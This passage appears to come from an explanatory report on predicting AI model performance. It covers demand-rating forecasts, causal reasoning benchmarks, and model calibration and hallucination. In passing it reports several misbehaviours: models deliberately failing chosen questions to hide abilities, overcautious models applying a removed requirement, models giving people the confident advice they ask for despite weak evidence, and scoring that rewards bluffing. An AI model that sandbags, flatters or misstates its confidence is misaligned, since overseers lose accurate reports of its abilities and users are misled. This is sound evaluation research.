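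The researchers made the predictions they tested with a more flexible method, a *random forest*. This is a large set of decision trees, each of which sorts questions by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the demand for logic is above 3. Together, the trees give a probability of success. The inputs are the 18 demand ratings and *unguessability*, the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. The researchers fit a separate forest to each model's past results. The forest doesn't use the model's ability profile, which serves to explain the model's results rather than predict them.

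The researchers compared the forest with two other predictors that use the question's text instead of ratings. One turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its typical use, averages the lists and feeds the result to another random forest. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they trained further to predict success directly from the question. That training took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model studied, while the forest built on demand ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the work of rating the questions.

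The researchers tested all three predictors on 15 models in three settings of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the predictors had data on other questions from the same tasks. In the second, the researchers held back whole tasks, and in the hardest they held back whole benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC, with the expected calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

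| Predictor | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Averaged word numbers | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned Llama at telling likely successes from likely failures. Their advantage grew on unfamiliar material, and on new benchmarks the averaged word numbers did slightly worse than guessing. The forest's calibration is more impressive. Even on new benchmarks, its stated probabilities were off by only about 4 percentage points on average, so a user averaging over many questions could take a 70% forecast fairly literally. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by one of the paper's secondary authors, also reports that the gain over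 the fine-tuned Llama was mainly in calibration.

The averages hide a weakness in forecasts for o1, a reasoning model. This matters more now than in 2025 because most of today's best models are reasoning models. For GPT-4o, the forest's AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, close to the fine-tuned Llama's 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses to gaps in the collection, which has few extremely hard questions and leaves many combinations of demands uncovered. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm it until someone fills the gaps. If the explanation is wrong, forecasts for today's best models may be less reliable than the averages suggest.

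### What the 88% figure means

Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* reported the 88% accuracy mentioned earlier for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, and the company repeated the figure when the Nature version came out. Neither announcement defines accuracy. The figure is probably an AUROC, because the preprint reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks. An AUROC measures how well the forest ranks successes above failures, not the share of its predictions that are correct.

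The two readings have different baselines. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, but GPT-4o passed 71% of the questions, so always predicting a pass would be correct 71% of the time. The announcements also present the figure as evidence of success on unfamiliar tasks, but the comparable figures in the preprint for entirely new benchmarks are 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-405B.

### Is it the abilities that predict?

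Good forecasts don't prove that the 18 scales correspond to 18 real abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales, chosen for their importance to the predictions, did about as well as all 18. They also attribute a substantial share of the predictive power to atypicality, volume and unguessability, which describe the question and its format more than any mental ability. This isn't a problem for forecasting, since a long, unusual question without answer options is riskier whatever the reason. But if a model fails a question because it is long, blaming weak reasoning misleads us about what else the model will get wrong.

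The method may also struggle to predict the failures that made jagged intelligence famous, which occur on questions most people get right. The levels reflect how few people can answer a question, so these questions should rate low on every scale, and the method should predict that a good model will succeed. The car wash question would presumably get low ratings, but most models failed it when it first circulated. The atypicality scale might identify some of these cases. Otherwise, the forest can predict such failures only if the collection has enough similar questions that the model got wrong.

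Zhou and colleagues point out that a developer who wanted to hide a model's abilities could also use the published rubrics to choose which questions it should fail, so that its profile looked believable.

### Tendencies as well as abilities

Some failures come from *propensities*, which are systematic tendencies such as avoiding risk. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cover them. More ability never makes a model more likely to fail, but too much or too little of a tendency can. In the paper's example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a model that is too cautious takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500.

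Each question therefore has a range of suitable levels, with a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. The chance of success is high inside the range and falls on both sides:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

θ is the model's level of the tendency, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. A is a scaling factor that makes the probability 1 in the middle of the range. The parameter a sets how steeply the probability falls outside the range, and the researchers raise it for narrow ranges. Without the upper limit, the formula reduces to the usual one for ability.

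Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four tendencies: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They pushed models from six families in each direction and had GPT-4.1 rate the range of the tendency that each question required. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and ability and tendency together predicted it better than either alone.

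The researchers deliberately made the questions easy so that ability would not decide the result. They note that tendencies have a much weaker effect on typical benchmarks, so it is unclear how much measuring them would add to everyday forecasts. The idea does help describe the overcautious models in the car wash experiments. These models kept applying a requirement after an edit had removed it, which looks more like a misplaced tendency than a missing ability.

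### How far the method reaches the four abilities

Metacognition is the best covered of the four abilities, with three scales: identifying relevant information, monitoring one's own thinking, and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. As demand on the last scale rose, the success of all 15 models fell steeply and in much the same way, so the rating is a useful predictor. However, the scale is narrower than its name suggests, because graders recorded only whether each answer was right and the models did not have to state their confidence. A model can therefore rate highly on it and still be poorly calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their chance of success before each of 1,140 coding tasks, and every model overestimated how many it would solve. The metacognition ratings also rose and fell closely with those for learning and abstraction,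 so it is hard to attribute a failure to one and not the other.

Spatial reasoning has one scale, and most of the 20 benchmarks rate 0 on it. Only one of the 63 tasks is meant to test spatial reasoning, and it supplies 34 of the 16,108 questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics don't properly cover navigation. The estimate of a model's spatial ability therefore rests on little evidence, most of it from questions that mainly test something else.

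The collection is also entirely text, which leaves out a large part of spatial reasoning. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 visual problems of 17 kinds, including counting connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine problems, or 10.6%, and none from 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding tests, solved 3.5%. These results date from July 2026, and the makers of both models have since released newer ones. But they show how large a gap can be without showing up in a text-only profile. Extending the existing scales to images wouldn't necessarily fix this, because rubrics based on human difficulty would rate these puzzles as easy if nearly everyone can solve them.

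Microsoft says that ADeLe can be extended to robots and to models that handle images. This would require new rubrics and a large collection of suitable tasks. The rubrics are the easier part, because once someone has written one, a language model can apply it to thousands of existing questions. The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, invites outside researchers to contribute rubrics and tasks.

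None of the scales measures long-horizon planning. The closest is volume, which rises with the time a person would need, but every item in the collection is a single question with a checkable answer, and the researchers excluded tasks that need long written answers. A model never has to act, see that something has gone wrong and change its plan. Zhou and colleagues say that they included few tests of this kind of interaction. A profile could therefore help to predict whether a model can work out one step of a house move, but it offers little evidence about whether the model will notice that a delay has upset the remaining steps.

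There is also no scale for causal inference. The hospital records described earlier would get ratings for quantitative reasoning, critical thinking and medical knowledge, and the forest might still correctly predict that a certain model will fail on them. But a forecaster relying on the profile would wrongly attribute the failure to arithmetic or medicine and expect the model to struggle with drug doses, when the real risk was in causal questions about sales figures.

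## How well do models reason about cause and effect?

The hospital records described earlier are easy to misread because the overall death rates suggest the wrong decision. The hospital wants to know what would happen if it stopped giving the drug, but the records show only what happened to the patients doctors chose to treat. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work underlies most tests of causal reasoning in AI, sorts such questions into three levels.

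*Association* concerns what occurs together, written P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among the cases where x occurred. *Intervention* concerns what an action would change, written P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone made x happen. A *counterfactual* question concerns how a past case would have ended if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it.

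### One set of records at three levels

A well-known example compares two treatments for kidney stones. The table shows how many patients each treatment helped.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on both small and large stones, yet B did better overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It arises here because large stones are harder to treat and doctors mostly gave those patients treatment A. Stone size is a *confounder*, something that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

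At the level of association, B wins by 83% to 78%. To answer the question about intervention, an analyst can use the adjustment formula, where z is stone size:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formula weights the success rate for each stone size by the share of all 700 patients with stones of that size. Of the 700, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones.

- Treatment A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
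- Treatment B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

Treatment A therefore does better, by about 83% to 78%. The raw percentages combine the same success rates with different weights, because 75% of A's patients had large stones and only 23% of B's did.

The result holds only if stone size is the only confounder. If doctors had also chosen treatments by age and the ages had not been written down, nobody could work out the effect from these records. Pearl calls such an effect *not identifiable*, and a good analyst would decline to estimate it. Adjusting for more variables isn't always safer, because adjusting for something the treatment changes, such as pain a week later, would hide part of the effect.

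Counterfactual questions need still more information. Suppose treatment B failed for a patient with a large stone, and we want to know whether A would have worked. In every 100 patients like this one, A would help about 73 and B about 69, so at least 4 would do well only with A. There could be as many as 31, which is everyone for whom B fails. The chance that A would have worked for this patient is therefore between roughly one in seven and certainty, and we can't narrow that range from the records.

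### The dispute over "causal parrots"

Early tests of language models mostly asked for causal facts. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, in *Causal reasoning and large language models*, gave models pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. Their best method was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than earlier algorithms. It used only the variables' names, not their measurements.

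Matej Zečević and colleagues objected that a model can answer causal questions without inference, because its training text already says, for example, that temperature falls with altitude. They called such models "causal parrots". According to the 2024 survey *Causality for Large Language Models*, the group's tests included 20 questions about chains of three to ten variables and six sets of known causal relationships, on subjects such as driving and cancer. The group concluded that models repeat causal relationships from their training data rather than working them out.

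A reasonable reply is that recall is a legitimate part of causal reasoning. A human analyst also needs outside knowledge to interpret the kidney-stone figures, because they don't show that stone size affects the choice of treatment. The two sides mainly disagree about how models will perform when no text contains the answer, so researchers began to write questions that models could not answer from memory alone.

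Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two of these tests. For CLadder, a program picks a causal structure and some probabilities, turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question, and computes the right answer. Some stories use nonsense words or contradict common sense. In Corr2Cause, a model is told which variables are correlated and judges which causal claims follow. Models of the time did only a little better than guessing on Corr2Cause, and early results on CLadder were not much better. Chi and colleagues drew the questions for CausalProbe-2024 from texts published too late to be in the models' training data. Models scored much lower on it than on older question sets.

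Reasoning models do better on these benchmarks. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.0%, OpenAI's o1 89.0% and o3-mini 92.2% on 100 CLadder questions. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) found that reasoning models also did better on Corr2Cause. The best models of 2026 regularly exceed 90% on CLadder, so it no longer shows much of a gap.

Whether the gap has really closed depends on why models used to fail and why they now succeed. A model can get a causal question wrong for at least three reasons. It may have recalled a fact or pattern when it needed to infer something, gathered the wrong evidence, or miscalculated. Each reason would lead a forecaster to expect different failures elsewhere.

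### Recall in place of inference

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* and looked for ways to answer them without causal reasoning. They found a shortcut for questions about a treatment's average effect. Many of these questions give the chance of the outcome with and without the treatment, then ask whether the treatment increases it. Comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the right answer, even when the question contains five more probabilities. Using the same shortcut on the overall success rates for kidney stones would lead to the wrong treatment.

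A random forest that saw only surface features of the CLadder questions reached 87% accuracy, about the same as current language models. Clarke and colleagues then deleted the description of the causal structure, without which many of the questions have no definite answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that scored highly on CLadder also did no better than guessing on CounterBench, a newer test with similar wording.

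Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned the patterns from CLadder questions in their training data. They can't confirm this for models whose training data is secret. A strong model might also find the shortcut while answering. Either way, a score above 90% on CLadder is poor evidence that a model can handle a new causal question, and the CounterBench result suggests that some models with high CLadder scores can't.

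A more direct way to detect recall is to disguise a famous dataset. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a test based on a job-training experiment that raised participants' 1978 earnings by an average of $1,794, a figure that appears throughout the research literature. The test resamples the data, renames the columns and shifts the treated group's earnings to change the true effect. A model that still reports about $1,794 is recalling the published figure instead of estimating the effect from the data.

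Recall doesn't explain everything, because models also make sensible causal judgements about things that have no meaning. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 undergraduates on situations in which two independent causes can produce the same effect, as when rain or a sprinkler wets a lawn. In some versions they replaced the names with random strings of characters. If the lawn is wet, learning that it rained should make the sprinkler a less likely culprit, which psychologists call *explaining away*. The researchers measured it as

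EA = P(cause 1 | effect, no cause 2) − P(cause 1 | effect, cause 2)

People scored only about 0.1, and most models scored much higher. People also changed their estimate of one cause after learning about the other when they knew nothing about the effect, although the instructions said the causes were independent. Most models did not make this mistake. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison of four models, found that all four made the same mistake to some degree.

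Dettki and colleagues also fitted each set of answers to a simple formula:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 when their cause is present and 0 when it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. If b is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the effect has a 10% chance with neither cause, 82% with one and 96% with both. Most models gave more weight to the stated causes and less to unmentioned ones than people did. The stories gave no probabilities, so neither the models nor the people were simply wrong. But a model that relies so heavily on stated causes could do badly on a real problem whose cause isn't mentioned.

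### Choosing what to test

The studies described so far gave models evidence that someone else had chosen. To test how a model gathers its own evidence, researchers often use the *blicket* task, which psychologists devised for children. Some objects, called blickets, switch on a machine. Under an OR rule any blicket is enough, and under an AND rule all of them are required. *Language agents mirror human causal reasoning biases* (GX-Chen et al., 2025) found that model-based agents reliably worked out OR rules but failed on AND rules. Adults have the same bias, but young children largely don't (*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, 2026).

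*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a machine that responds to "nexioms", a made-up name that neither people nor models would associate with the old experiments. Players had four objects, two of them nexioms, and could test any combination as often as they liked. To succeed, they had to name the right objects and the right rule. For each rule, the researchers tested 51 adults and ran each of six models 24 times.

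| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

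Five of the six models did worse than adults on the AND rule, but GPT-5 did considerably better. Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers. But they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

GPT-5 was not very efficient. In its successful AND games it ran 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. Five tests are enough, because a player can put all four objects on the machine, then remove each one in turn and see which removals switch it off. Even trying every object alone and then every pair takes at most ten. *Separable Pathways* and *Failing to Falsify* (2026) both use the blicket task to study how learners search, and the latter measures how often a model runs tests that conflict with its current guess rather than tests that fit it.

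*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) comes closer to a real investigation than a test with four objects and one machine. Each of its simulated worlds contains a system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, that now produces less than it used to. The agent can run up to 15 experiments to work out why, and then has to propose a fix. It can choose among about 25 controls. Some act on the cause, while others only relieve the symptom, do harm or do nothing. The controls have realistic names but randomly assigned causal roles, so knowledge of greenhouses is an unreliable guide. This makes *ACED* a good test of the objection that models only repeat causal claims from their training data.

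The agent passes if its fix achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best available fix and it explains the cause mostly correctly. Across three runs on 54 worlds, GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the time on average, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, stayed below 4%. Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each investigation got, as percentages of worlds in each model's first run.

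| | Tested a relevant control by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 often failed to isolate a control that mattered. The GPT-6 models usually isolated one, but then failed to find the right dose or a second control that was needed alongside it. Agents rarely had trouble interpreting a good result, since those that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time.

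The same researchers wrote a second set of tasks in which the question names the comparison to make. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the basic questions correctly in at least one harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models at the set's harder decisions, although it repaired almost nothing when it had to work out for itself what to test.

The repair scores are less damning than they look. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 53% of worlds, compared with 51% for a simple program that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them. But the program kept all its data, whereas the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra its full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%, so part of its failure came from the harness. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents only with programs, not with people.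 The results show what these agents fail at, but without a human baseline it is unclear how large the capability gap is, or whether there is one.

### Design and calculation

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) separately scores whether a model chooses a valid causal analysis and whether it computes the right estimate. It has 174 questions about 139 real datasets, taken from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. GPT-5.3, which could run code, chose the right broad strategy for 81% of the questions but got every detail of the design right for only 38%. Its estimates were better, with half within 13.5% of the reference answer and 83% inside the reference study's margin of error.

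The 38% probably exaggerates the weakness, because 28 of the 108 failures were naming errors. In studies that compare people just above and just below a cut-off, the model gave the wrong technical name to the kind of average it was estimating. The more serious mistake, in 42 cases, was leaving out variables that the analysis needed to adjust for, the same error that makes kidney-stone treatment B look better.

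In another 24 failures, the model mistook a single study of home visits to young children for a randomised trial. Sawarni and colleagues attribute this to the word "assignment" in the question. The model may also have remembered that the original programme was a randomised trial, which no longer holds for the teaching version of the data because it leaves out a non-random group of treated children.

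Code that runs can still produce the wrong answer. In *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026), models wrote analyses of 100 simulated datasets. Of the 426 analyses that ran without an error message, 15.5% failed the check, either because the estimate was more than 50% off or because there was no usable estimate. With a tolerance of 10%, 27.2% failed. In an earlier trial, models from two companies produced the same wrong estimate, 5.075 against a correct value of 1.428, so checking whether the models agreed would not have caught the error.

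The researchers then made each of nine models commit to a design before it saw any data. The models recovered the right estimate and its uncertainty 15.0% of the time with their own designs, and 51.5% of the time when given the reference design and its technical conventions. Choosing the design was therefore a large part of the difficulty. Some of the remaining failures came from limits on answer length. Claude models had helped write the reference designs, and on the two newest problems only Claude models benefited from them. The models tested predate GPT-6 Astra, so the gain from better designs is more informative than the low scores.

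For newer models, the hardest part seems to be deciding whether the data can answer the question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 agents by giving them a story, a table of imperfect measurements and questions from all three of Pearl's levels. Some of the questions had no valid answer. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and unmeasured soil conditions affect both irrigation and erosion. Every agent worked out the causal structure from the stories almost perfectly, and problems with tools or code were the least common failures. The most common reasoning error was claiming that the data could reveal an effect when they couldn't. Some models that got nearly every answerable question right declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

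GPT-6 Astra was much better at this. On questions with a definite right answer, including those where the right answer was to decline, it scored 96.1% on an exam modelled on real datasets and 90.4% on a harder one. It was weaker at stating how uncertain its estimates were, and all 12 agents tended to give ranges that were too narrow. Some of the wrong claims also resemble normal practice, because economists often use something like the subsidy to estimate an effect. But they need extra assumptions to extend the result to the whole population, and those were missing from the stories.

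Calculation errors are the easiest of these failures to remove, because code can do the arithmetic and training also helps. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that training a small model on formal causal problems also improved it on CLadder and three other causal tests. These errors are unlikely to last, particularly now that AI systems are proving open problems in mathematics.

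### What a causal weakness predicts

The evidence gives little reason to expect a strong model of late 2026 to fail on the hospital records described earlier, because someone has already chosen the comparison and recorded the confounder, the severity of each patient's illness. The model is more likely to fail if the records omit severity or if it has to decide what to measure.

We would expect an agent with this weakness to find one cause of a fault and stop looking. Chen and colleagues saw this in worlds where two independent causes each explained part of the loss. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 2% of 60 such worlds, and GPT-6 Astra repaired 6% of a smaller set. The agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes. They did no better when a treatment helped one group and harmed another, a pattern that matters in medicine. The simple programs also failed on both kinds of world, so the problems may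 be hard for any investigator with only 15 experiments. Even so, a company that uses one of these agents to trace a fault should check for a second cause after the first repair.

An agent with this weakness should also choose experiments badly, changing several things at once or stopping before it finds the right dose. Models often made both mistakes in the repair worlds, although the best ones avoided the first. Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate rose by 13 points when the researchers doubled its limit to 30 experiments. Such mistakes should therefore be more common where experiments are expensive, as in clinical trials, than in software, where an agent can run hundreds.

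A model with this weakness should also recommend policies based on a correlation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested this with six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI. Each reported a correlation that was too weak to show that the technology had caused the result. Okumura asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 either to interpret the evidence or to give practical advice. The models were appropriately cautious in 92% to 100% of cases when interpreting the evidence, but in only 7% to 18% when giving advice. When the prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a justification for one, only one answer in 200 was cautious.

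Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical advice from the perspective of causal relationships. This one-sentence prompt restored caution in 71% to 100% of cases. Because the prompt hints strongly at what is wrong, the result doesn't show that the models would have found the problem on their own. But they clearly had the relevant knowledge, so this failure looks more like a tendency to give people the advice they request than a missing ability. A manager who asks one of these models how to expand a promising scheme will probably get a plan, while one who asks whether the scheme caused the improvement will probably get a warning.

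## Do models know what they do not know?

The models in Okumura's test could recognise weak evidence but rarely checked their advice against it. This kind of checking is part of metacognition, which involves several separate skills. *Monitoring* is judging whether an answer is right. *Self-assessment* is judging in advance whether one can do a task. *Control* is acting on those judgements by stopping, checking or changing method. A model with good monitoring but poor control might rightly give a diagnosis low confidence and still recommend surgery.

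### How researchers measure self-knowledge

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), the researchers asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Such numbers are easy to collect but often crude. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models' stated confidence in their code clustered on the same few values whether the code was right or wrong.

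Evaluators can also look at *token probabilities*, the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. If a model names a date as a village mayor's birthday but gave that date a probability of 4%, it is guessing, however certain the sentence sounds. This method works best for short or multiple-choice answers, because a longer answer can be worded in many ways and the probability is split among them. Some developers don't release these probabilities.

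Another check is to ask the same question several times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Answers that vary this much are a good sign that the model is guessing, although this check won't catch a model that makes the same mistake every time.

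Evaluators also count *abstentions*, the questions a model declines to answer, and check whether it would have got them wrong. Finally, they can make a model bet on its own performance by offering a reward for success and a penalty for failure before it starts. This tests self-assessment and control together, and the evaluator doesn't have to trust the model's stated confidence.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early and fairly encouraging study. The researchers found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format. On many tasks, these models could also propose an answer and then estimate well the probability that it was true. The researchers also trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, the chance that they knew it. This ability carried over only partly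 to new kinds of task, where the estimates were poorly calibrated.

### Good ranking with bad numbers

A model can have a perfect AUROC and still be badly overconfident, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and states 99% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one. Every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But none of the answers at 90% is right, and the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.90, or about 0.46.

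This model can still show someone which answers to check first, but it will mislead anyone who takes its 90% literally. A developer could fix the numbers by testing the model on similar questions and relabelling its 90% as 0%. Relabelling would not help a model that gives the same confidence to right and wrong answers.

Relabelling also works only when new questions resemble the old ones. *Predictive metacognition* tested models on questions about common misconceptions and on questions about everyday common sense, which were new to them. Every model had a higher calibration error on the common-sense questions, even though the models got more of them right. Extra training in self-monitoring made the increase smaller.

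Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* that models with expert-level exam scores still had trouble recognising the limits of their medical knowledge and identifying questions that lacked the information needed for an answer. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reran their 1,373-question test on a small, older model and a newer, stronger one.

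| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Noticed that the right option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Noticed that the question had no known answer | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 improved on every measure, and its calibration error is small. However, it missed about 44% of the impossible questions and gave high average confidence to the answers it got wrong. The small calibration error alone was therefore not enough to predict that the model would handle impossible questions safely.

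### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text, and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to learn from a single mention. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

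Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that this has only partly worked because developers tune and choose models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. When wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

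In an example from the team's 2026 article in Nature, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined many more questions and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and telling the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

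p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering pays when this is above 0, which happens when p > L / (1 + L). To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, the evaluator sets

L = t / (1 − t)

because L / (1 + L) then equals t.

| Confidence needed to answer (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

At t = 0.75, a model with a 70% chance of being right should decline, because its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. With an 80% chance it should answer, for an expected score of 0.2. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.)

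Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple remedy: the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
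|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Every model also lost some right answers, so using the check would lower all four on a leaderboard based on accuracy. When the researchers stated the scoring in each question, the check improved the score at every penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had declined every question, even though they had been told the rules.

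### Would different scoring be enough?

Those negative scores also give reason to doubt that scoring is the whole explanation, because a model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should not score below zero once it knows the penalty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about scoring but lists other causes of overconfidence. Training on human ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are right, and models have no mechanism for separating their own ignorance from ambiguity in the question. If so, better scoring would reward models for abstaining without helping them tell when they should.

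Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that learns to follow stated penalties might still guess when unsure in ordinary conversation. Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" also ignores useful answers in between, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday. Web search reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when the search fails.

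Incentives seem to affect how often models guess, at least during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. This shows that developers can reduce guessing by rewarding abstention, but not how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks.

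### How much do late-2026 models bluff?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs a knowledge benchmark that already penalises errors. Its net score ranges from −100 to 100, with 0 for a model that is wrong as often as it is right. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test came out in November 2025, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54. The true improvement is probably larger, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

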